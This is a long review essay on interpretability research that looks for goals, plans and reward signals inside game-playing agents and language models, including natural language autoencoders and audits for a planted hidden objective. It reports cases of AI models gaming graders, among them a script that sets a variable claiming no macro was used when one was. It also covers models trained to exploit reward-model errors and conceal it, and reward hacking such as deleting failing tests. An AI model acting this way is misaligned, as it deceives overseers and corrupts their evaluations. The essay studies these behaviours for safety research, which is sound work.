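Philosophers have mostly studied representations of how things are. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks about *directive states*, which shape what a system does. A heartbeat makes blood circulate, but it would be odd to say that it represents an instruction to circulate. Ward argues that a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions:

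- It can bring about an outcome through different behaviours, depending on the circumstances.
- It makes a specific contribution to that outcome, so that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome.

A state in the brain's premotor cortex that causes grasping can qualify, because it leads to different finger and arm movements for different objects. The Watt governor, a device on a steam engine, does not qualify, because its spinning arms can move a valve in only one way, through a fixed set of linked parts.

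The thermostat's 20°C setting seems to pass. The thermostat can reach that temperature by heating or cooling the room, and changing the setting to 21 makes the room one degree warmer. If some state inside the CoinRun agent leads it to run on flat ground and jump near obstacles, and always takes it to the right, that state may represent "right". It doesn't represent the coin, because it stops leading the agent to the coin once the coin moves.

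Overseers could turn this into an experiment. Suppose they suspect that a pattern of activations in the service model represents "this line working by tonight". They could block the usual repair and see whether the same pattern now leads the model to book an engineer or reroute the call. They could also alter the pattern slightly, so that it refers to tomorrow or to another customer's line, and see whether the model's actions change to match. The pattern would fail these tests if it only ever triggered a stock apology.

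This test is stricter than asking whether a probe can predict the outcome, but engineers need a candidate pattern before they can begin, and they have to decide what counts as a different behaviour. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different behaviours, the heart passes after all. Ward suggests letting the purpose of the explanation decide, or counting two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as different, but acknowledges problems with both. For a service model, the first suggestion may be good enough, since engineers can agree that booking a repair and rerouting a call are different actions.

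A more serious gap for alignment is that Ward's two conditions don't distinguish instrumental goals from final ones. A pattern that gets a line working by several routes meets both conditions whether the model's final goal is a working line or the score of five that usually follows.

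## What has been found inside small game-playing agents?

Simple games are a good place to look for goals, because researchers can see and rearrange everything an agent responds to. But other things are easily mistaken for a goal. A mouse in a maze has to know where the cheese is whether it seeks the cheese or avoids it, so finding that knowledge in an agent doesn't show that the cheese is its goal. An agent may also hold a *plan*, meaning the moves it is going to make, without anything that shows what the plan is for.

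The strength of the evidence varies too. Probes provide only correlations, while intervening on an agent's activations can show that the agent uses them.

### Subtracting a goal from the weights

Jose, Colognese's co-author, tried to isolate an agent's goal by comparing its weights before and after it learned a new one:

1. Train an agent on reward A until it knows its environment well. Call its weights M_A.
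2. Train it further on a different reward, B, in the same environment. Call the new weights M_B.
3. Treat the difference, M_B − M_A, as the change in its goal.

The idea was that the agent already knew its way around, so the main thing left to learn was what to aim for. To test this, Jose subtracted the change from the first agent:

new weights = M_A − (M_B − M_A)

If the change was a change of goal, subtracting it should make the agent avoid whatever reward B encouraged. Subtracting it would also damage the agent's skills, so Jose briefly retrained the agent on reward A to let any avoidance show, but none appeared.

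One explanation is that the agent's weights store ready-made habits, so it doesn't work out each move from a goal and knowledge of the environment. Training on reward B would then change those habits as well, and perhaps also how the agent represents its surroundings. The test also assumed that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect, which can be false even for a network that just multiplies its input by two weights in turn. With weights (1, 1), it multiplies the input by 1. If training moves them to (3, 3), it multiplies the input by 9. Subtracting the same change from the original weights gives (−1, −1), which again multiplies the input by 1.

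Jose then suggested training copies of the first agent on many unrelated rewards and averaging the changes. Changes in habits and knowledge might partly cancel, leaving what the changes in goal have in common. But the new goals also differ from each other, so they might cancel too, in which case averaging might show where a network's goal is stored but not what it is. The idea remained a proposal.

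The experiment was an intervention, but it found no goal, plan or object. This result is only weak evidence that there was no goal, because Jose ran the experiment quickly and did not choose the two rewards carefully.

### Which objects does a maze-solving network keep track of?

Colognese and Jose (2023) then tried a more modest approach, looking for the objects whose locations a network tracks, because a mouse needs the location of its target but not of an irrelevant object.

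They compared three networks of the same design. Langosco and colleagues had trained two of them, one that goes to the cheese and one that goes to the top right corner. The third had random weights and no training. Colognese and Jose trained probes on layers throughout each network to predict where objects were, and made two predictions:

- The cheese's location would be easier to read from the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than from those of the other two.
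- In mazes with both cheese and a red gem, the later layers of the cheese-seeking network would make the cheese and the mouse easy to locate, but not the gem.

Both predictions held. The gem's position was about as hard to find in the cheese-seeking network as in the untrained one, so training had apparently not taught the network to track it.

An overseer who already knew that the target was either the cheese or the gem could use these scores to pick the cheese. But the mouse's own location, which isn't its target, also scored highly. The scores would look the same for a network that avoided cheese. The method also failed to identify the goal of the corner-seeking network, because all three networks kept track of the top right corner.

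Colognese and Jose originally described probe scores as a stand-in for *mutual information*, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. A reader pointed out that this was wrong, and they accepted the correction. A network computes its activations from its input, so it can't add any information about the maze:

I(location; activations) ≤ I(location; input)

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in any of four squares. A picture of the maze contains 2 bits of information about the cheese's location, and no layer of a network given that picture can contain more. A probe's score measures how accessible this information is, so it may still be higher on a later layer than on the picture if the network has put the location into a form that a simple probe can use.

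The comparison between networks still holds after this correction, but a low score for the gem doesn't show that the network no longer encodes the gem's location. The study found object locations encoded in the networks, and its evidence is correlational.

### Moving the mouse by changing one number

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) went further and edited a network's activations in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised. They used another of the mouse networks from Langosco and colleagues, one with 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

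The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner is partly predictable. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between them. A formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. If only the length of the route affected the choice, straight-line distance would make no difference, so seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger cheese-seeking. This looks more like the messy goals Carlsmith describes than a single goal stored in one place.

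A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works roughly like a map of the maze. The researchers looked through the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

To test what these channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure should be close to zero, so they probably carry other information too.

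The researchers then chose a destination by hand and set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They couldn't send it everywhere, and the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner.

To measure how well it worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per-move probabilities, not the rate at which the mouse reaches the square. If each move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole path only 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% of the time, although it might still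 arrive after a detour. With 0.695, the figure would be 2.6%.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

They also tried a cruder edit to the whole layer. They recorded its activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference the cheese made while the mouse was running. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and it usually behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference instead had no effect on cheese-seeking.

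Mini and colleagues describe what they found as goal representations. A reader of the group's first account objected that the edited channel might only encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place, which includes the channel. He agreed that editing beliefs would not reliably control a much more capable agent.

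The edits show that the network uses the channels and that high values attract the mouse rather than repel it, which the probes could not show. The same edited activation can also produce different moves in different mazes, which is one of Ward's conditions for representing an outcome. But the channels only mark an object's location. The mouse goes there because of how later layers use that mark, which the researchers did not work out.

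*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looks at the last convolutional layer of the same network, close to where it chooses a move. High values in one channel there mean "go up". When the cheese is in its usual region, they almost always appear when the way to the cheese is up. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time when the values are high, but this usually takes it towards the corner and away from the cheese.

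Setting this channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%, over 1,000 mazes. The cheese was always in the bottom right corner, so going up was rarely useful, and the edit is not a general fix. It does show that the channel influences the mouse's moves. The channel contains the mouse's next step, which is even less like a goal than the cheese's location is.

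### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the agents in these studies get 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box they put on a target, and lose 0.1 for every step.

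DRC is a type of agent that carries activations over from one move to the next and runs its layers several times before each move. Its developers gave it no simulator of the game to plan with, but it solves more Sokoban levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move, which suggests that it might have learned to plan anyway. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that it moves in circles at the start of a level to gain computing time.

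Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the board alone. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate during five steps in which the researchers made the agent wait.

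To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the agent's activations using the patterns their probes had learned, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the way to go. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

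| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the controls varied widely between random patterns, but the edits based on the probes did better in every case. This is strong evidence that the agent has a plan and acts on it.

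In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a similar agent makes its plans. Individual channels contain the plan, so they didn't need probes. If the channel for "right" is active at a square, a box on that square will be pushed to the right. Wiping the stored values of the 59 channels that hold plans reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some of that difference is due to wiping more channels, but wiping a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share solved by 41.3%.

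The agent builds a plan in roughly this way:

1. The network activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Its weights extend these fragments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths for a box compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

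The researchers understood the agent well enough to improve it by hand. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent, which had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues say their agent settles the question of whether mesa-optimizers exist. They cite its planning process and a learned value function, since the activations along a path work rather like a score for following it. These scores differ from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a longer path should score lower, but the activations don't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because the fragments of a shorter path meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

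The evidence for planning is very good, but the evidence for an explicit objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, seems weaker. The agent prefers short paths, but an overseer would not find this preference in its path scores, because it comes from how quickly the plan grows. Its preference for targets is spread across the weights that start paths at targets and those that stop them there. In its slides, the team describes the agent as having "sort of a value function", and FAR AI's *Pacing outside the box RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban* cautions that it may not behave as a utility maximizer.

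A plan could still be very useful to an overseer. In the 2024 study, the agent's activations predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead, which would leave time to stop it before a bad move. But the overseer would have to judge each plan separately, and would not know what the agent would aim for on a board with no targets.

Researchers have also studied the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think the Sokoban critic probably just counts the active squares in the plan. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied the critic of an agent in a game about gathering resources and making tools. They slightly changed the agent's observations and measured the effect on the critic's estimate. The critic had learned when a diamond can be collected and that food and water affect health. It also used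 the tools and materials the agent was carrying as a measure of progress.

Changing the input is an intervention, and it revealed something closer to a success metric than to a target state. The intervention doesn't show that the agent's moves follow that metric, and in CoinRun they did not.

### Can we give an agent a different goal?

Sokoban is a poor test of whether an agent's planning can serve a new goal, because there is little else to do in the game. Bush therefore used Craftax in *Searching for Goals*. Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It rewards an agent for many achievements that involve surviving, fighting monsters, gathering materials and making tools. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had about 5 million weights and was trained for a billion steps.

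Bush first trained probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations. The agent's surroundings and belongings often make it obvious what it should do next, so the accuracy was no evidence that the agent represents a goal. Steering the agent with the probes' patterns did not make it pursue other goals.

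A second method worked better. It resembles Jose's, except that it adds a change in weights instead of subtracting it:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps on a single new reward, such as killing cows, and penalise large changes to its weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Copy only those into the original agent.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the retrained agent's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough for it to do as well as the retrained one on the new reward. This also worked for rewards such as making torches and building bridges across water.

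This intervention changes what the agent pursues, but a few influential weights need not contain a goal. The new weights might only strengthen a reflex such as "attack a cow if one is nearby", which would earn plenty of reward without any planning. The penalty on changes may also have helped confine the new behaviour to a few weights, so the result doesn't show that the original agent stored its goals so compactly.

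Bush concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and that these are at least partly retargetable. Bush found no sign of long-term reasoning that could be pointed at a new goal. The agent also seems to have separate weights for separate goals, with no common set that could be redirected to any goal. This counts against Jose's averaging idea, at least for this agent, because there may be no single place for the average to reveal.

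The method also requires a round of training with a reward for the new goal before there are any weights to copy. An overseer could use it to make the agent hunt cows, but not to find out what an unfamiliar agent was already trying to do.

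## What has been read inside language models?

A language model often gets its immediate goal from its instructions. If a telephone company tells its model to get a customer's line working, a probe can find that instruction in the model's activations, but this doesn't show why the model follows it.

Most studies of language models have read information that would be useful to a model whatever its goal, such as where a target is, how likely the model is to succeed, or whether somebody is checking its work. A few have looked for the goal itself, in models that researchers had deliberately given one.

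### A map and the next few moves

The agent that picked up useless keys in the study by Arghal and colleagues was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It received each maze as text, reasoned about it, and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The researchers also trained probes to predict, from the model's activations and a square's coordinates, whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Running a probe on every square produced a map.

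In 11 × 11 mazes, a small neural network probe labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. However, the linear probe was at a disadvantage because it could only add the coordinates to the activations, and finding the goal requires comparing them. The non-linear probe usually marked several squares around the true goal as the goal, but its single best guess was less than two steps away on average, even in 15 × 15 mazes.

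The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the map, which suggests that the agent often went wrong because its internal map was inaccurate. Reading the map could help an overseer tell an agent with a bad map from one with a different goal, since the two can look the same from the outside. Some of the matches may be luck, since there are only four moves and an open maze often has two good ones. The agent's moves also matched the real maze slightly better than the decoded map, with about 87% of them optimal there.

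Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the agent reasoned, and 66.5% of the time from activations afterwards. From the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because paths often continue in the same direction. This plan is much shorter and less reliable than those researchers have read in Sokoban agents.

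The evidence that the model uses what the probes read is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones recorded when the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's choice of move only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it answers. Replacing every layer where the model reads the maze is close to showing it a different maze. Replacing single layers at the places where the probes worked had no useful effect.

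### Does a model track its expected reward?

A system with a success metric has some internal quantity that rises as its prospects improve. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such a quantity in models answering mathematics and reasoning questions. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward partway through an answer is

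V(s) = P(the final answer is right | the question and the answer so far, s)

They trained a probe to estimate V from the activations in one layer, then removed the inputs that mattered least to it. The probe did about as well with less than 1% of the layer's neurons, meaning individual numbers among its activations. By analogy with the brain, the paper calls these *value neurons*. It uses *dopamine neurons* for another small group, which predict how much V changes from one paragraph to the next:

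δ = γV(after the paragraph) − V(before the paragraph)

Suppose the discount γ is 1. If a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to 90%, δ is +0.5. If an error in the next paragraph lowers that chance to 30%, δ is −0.6. In two worked examples, one of these neurons peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical error.

Before the model had written anything, the value neurons predicted only modestly well whether it would answer correctly. Xu and colleagues measured how often the probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The average across four models and two sets of questions was 0.67. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the value neurons on both sets. By the end of an answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8 in the models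 they checked.

To test whether value neurons matter to the model, the researchers set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model they used, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, normally gets 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems right. These are its scores after each change:

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
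| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Neurons that best predict the next word | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons ranked highest by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

The model clearly needs these neurons for mathematics. Setting the ones in layer 2 to zero also lowered its scores on two other sets of reasoning questions, by 40.2 and 16.0 points, but changed its scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically about reward. The difference might also arise because long answers are easier to disrupt, since a model has many more chances to make a mistake in a page of working than in the name of a city. The researchers call their causal evidence preliminary and note that it may also be confounded if the chosen neurons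 overlap with ones that simply have very large activations.

None of this shows that the model chooses its words in order to raise V. A customer service model could predict its rating accurately because its goal is to get fives, or because angry customers are easy to recognise. In the study's closest test, a program used the dopamine neurons to pick the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random, but the program made the choices, not the model. A more direct test would raise the value signal during a bad line of reasoning and see whether the model persisted with it.

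### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only what researchers have thought to look for. This is a serious problem for reading goals, because the most worrying goals may be ones overseers haven't considered. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is meant to avoid this problem by translating activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how they built several at Anthropic.

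An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Each step of training works like this:

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations, h, at one point in one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
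3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce h.
4. The verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to h, and the researchers adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error.

They report the result as

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are useless for reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is perfect. The paper's NLAs reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

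The verbaliser gets no feedback on whether its descriptions are true, and the score does not require them to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to say what a language model reading a passage must be "thinking about". This keeps the descriptions readable but also builds in one model's guess about what activations contain. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

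The method has already helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker even though the question was in English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. A probe probably wouldn't have led them to these examples, since nobody would have thought to train one to detect that a user writing in English was really a Russian speaker.

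### Does the model know that it is being graded?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's belief that it is being tested. They sampled 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the NLA's description at any of those points referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. On a test of whether it would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of transcripts counted as aware, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations on Claude's website, it was less than 1%.

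Checking 50 points per transcript makes false alarms more likely. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 4.9% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would wrongly count as aware. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer. Measured awareness also fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests that the researchers rewrote to seem more realistic, as expected if the measure works.

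The NLA can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of what the model had written. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

Awareness of a grader is more specific than awareness of a test, since it concerns what will earn a high score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned one and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it.

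If that description is right, it identifies the purpose of an action, not just what the model was aware of. It doesn't identify the model's final goal, because the model might want to mislead the grader for the score itself or for something a high score would bring. It is also one example, which the researchers chose because it was revealing.

To test causation, the researchers reused the prompt that made o3 answer 4 when a user asked for an odd number. When the prompt included a line describing a reward for even numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed the reward in those descriptions to a penalty for even numbers, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at a single point in the prompt.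 The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random changes.

Changing a belief about reward inside the model produced a matching change in its behaviour, so this experiment comes closer than any probe to showing what the belief does. But the model may have been following the line about reward as an instruction rather than seeking reward. The effect also depended on the size of the reward in the prompt and on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the version of the model that customers use.

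*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) proposes a monitor that uses a fine-tuned model's activations to detect reward hacking while the model is still writing its answer. A monitor like this would add little for crude hacks, such as deleting a failing test, because an ordinary check of the files would catch them. It would be much more useful for hacks that leave no obvious trace, but developers have fewer confirmed examples of those to train it on.

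As with metagaming, a model can be aware of its grader without acting on that awareness. If the telephone company's model knew which calls the company records, the company would still have to compare the model's behaviour on recorded and unrecorded calls to find out whether the model acts on that knowledge.

### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can score an attempt to read a model's goal only if someone already knows what the goal is. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers therefore planted a goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked others to find it.

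The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They trained the model on documents that presented these errors as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited errors outside the 47. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that the model believes reward models score them highly, so this is good evidence that it had learned to pursue a high score and not just a set of odd habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit that it was pursuing a high score.

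Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Their access differed mainly in that three teams could search a sample of the training data and the fourth could not. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The successful teams found the few documents that described the invented errors, and could then get the whole list by reading the documents or asking the model about them.

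The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations down into many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. People work out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and found one that responded to documents about errors in reward models.

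Anthropic also ran an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, with the same sentence as the query, and it found the documents just as well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so finding them didn't require interpretability.

In another test, the sparse autoencoder helped explain why a model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text only turned up more recipes. But while the model was writing its recipe, features about reward-model errors were active alongside the ones about cooking, and switching the reward-model features on and off showed that they helped cause this behaviour. Overseers need this kind of link between a behaviour and its reason. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the work did not settle whether interpretability helps with audits in practice, and warned against reading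 much into a comparison of four teams.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later set a harder version of the task, in which an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated a similar model without access to its training data. According to Anthropic, the agent found the underlying cause between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder, this time trained on generic text, had features for things like chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying cause.

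A single run with an NLA therefore still fails at least 85% of the time. If runs were independent, the probability that at least one of ten would find the cause would be between 1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72% and 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%. But eight or nine of the telephone company's ten reports on its model would probably be wrong, and the company would need a way to recognise the right one.

The auditor also had help that it wouldn't have with an unfamiliar model. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors there. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular quirks but not reward models. When the researchers let the auditor search the documents used to plant the goal, it found the answer so easily that the NLA was almost a distraction.

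To win, the auditor had to show that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. A model could know this without wanting to exploit anything. The evidence that this model wanted to exploit those errors came from its behaviour, which included repeatedly putting chocolate in recipes.

### Invented explanations

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such errors are easy to catch by checking the description against the passage, but further training did not make them noticeably less common.

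Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some patterns that help distinguish true statements from false ones. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and a statement that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be a good test of any single statement.

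All of these checks test statements about the text. A statement about what the model wants can't be checked against any passage. The verbaliser is a capable language model, and it might detect that an activation involves an impatient customer and a free router, then add a motive because one would make sense there.

The reconstruction score gives only limited protection against this. Suppose the service model has one pattern of activations when it aims for working lines and another when it aims for fives. A verbaliser that always swapped the two descriptions would get the same score as an accurate one, as long as the reconstructor had learned the swap. Descriptions score well if they tell activations apart, whether or not they are true. Starting from a model that already uses words in their normal sense makes a complete swap unlikely, but it does much less to rule out small errors, such as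 writing "wants to please the customer" when the model wants the customer's rating, if the two nearly always go together.

A true description can also mislead a reader who infers too much from it. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum to do with a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces which parts of a network influence an answer, showed that the model had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on its own result.

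Some newer tools are less likely to produce made-up explanations. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses a fixed linear calculation at each layer to list concepts that the model represents there, so its output can't include a made-up explanation of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they describe it as early work. But if the list contains "customer", "rating" and "router", the overseer still has to work out which of them the model is aiming for.

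### Would an unplanted goal be harder to find?

A goal that arises by itself in training would probably be harder for the NLA to describe than the planted objective, for at least two reasons. First, the model had read an invented academic paper about errors in reward models, so there were ready-made words for what it was doing, and the NLA sometimes named the university that had supposedly published the paper. A goal that arises by itself might have no name, in the model or anywhere else. Second, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its own information into words.

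These exercises also planted only one objective, and the auditors knew that something was wrong and that it had one explanation. If Carlsmith is right that real systems will often have a messy mixture of drives, there may be no single cause behind a model's odd behaviours. However, a goal that shaped a model's behaviour throughout a long training run might leave a clearer mark on its activations than one that researchers added at the end. Nobody has a confirmed natural example to compare with, which is why researchers plant goals.

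### Who has to be convinced?

Suppose the telephone company's engineers get the reading "wants high ratings, whether or not the line works" and ask the directors to withdraw a profitable model. The directors can't check the reading, and they can reasonably point out that the tool's readings are sometimes made up and that the model's transcripts look fine. Redwood Research argues that evidence of misalignment must rest partly on behaviour to convince other people.

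I think this is right about most decisions that are expensive or public, and the successes so far fit it. The explanation of the Russian replies became convincing once the researchers had found the faulty training examples. In the forbidden macro case, anyone can see that the script contains both a macro and a variable denying it. The researchers used the reading to learn where to look, or what a strange piece of behaviour was for. The telephone company could use its reading in the same way, by setting up calls in which the action that earns a high rating differs from the one that gets the line working.

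The argument applies less to decisions that a developer can make alone and with little to lose. If the company has to pick one of 100 equally good models, an imperfect reading is a fair reason to avoid a particular model, and nobody outside needs persuading. The argument is most worrying for the case that first motivated reading goals, where a model behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm. A reading might then be the only warning, and few people would have reason to trust it.

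### Why have the laboratories changed their priorities?

Two of the main groups in this research have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems and would measure its progress on test tasks. The summary of *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by team member Nanda, describes these as tasks on today's models that stand in for important safety problems.

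Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to focus on breaking models down into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. It now puts more weight on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't write about and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

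One reason to look inside models is that their written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems. Lindsey notes that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

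So the demand for internal readings is growing, but mostly for investigating why a model did one thing on one occasion, or for monitoring models for a known type of trouble quickly and with little compute. NLAs are better suited to investigation, because they produce hundreds of words for every activation they translate, which takes too much compute to do for everything a model writes.

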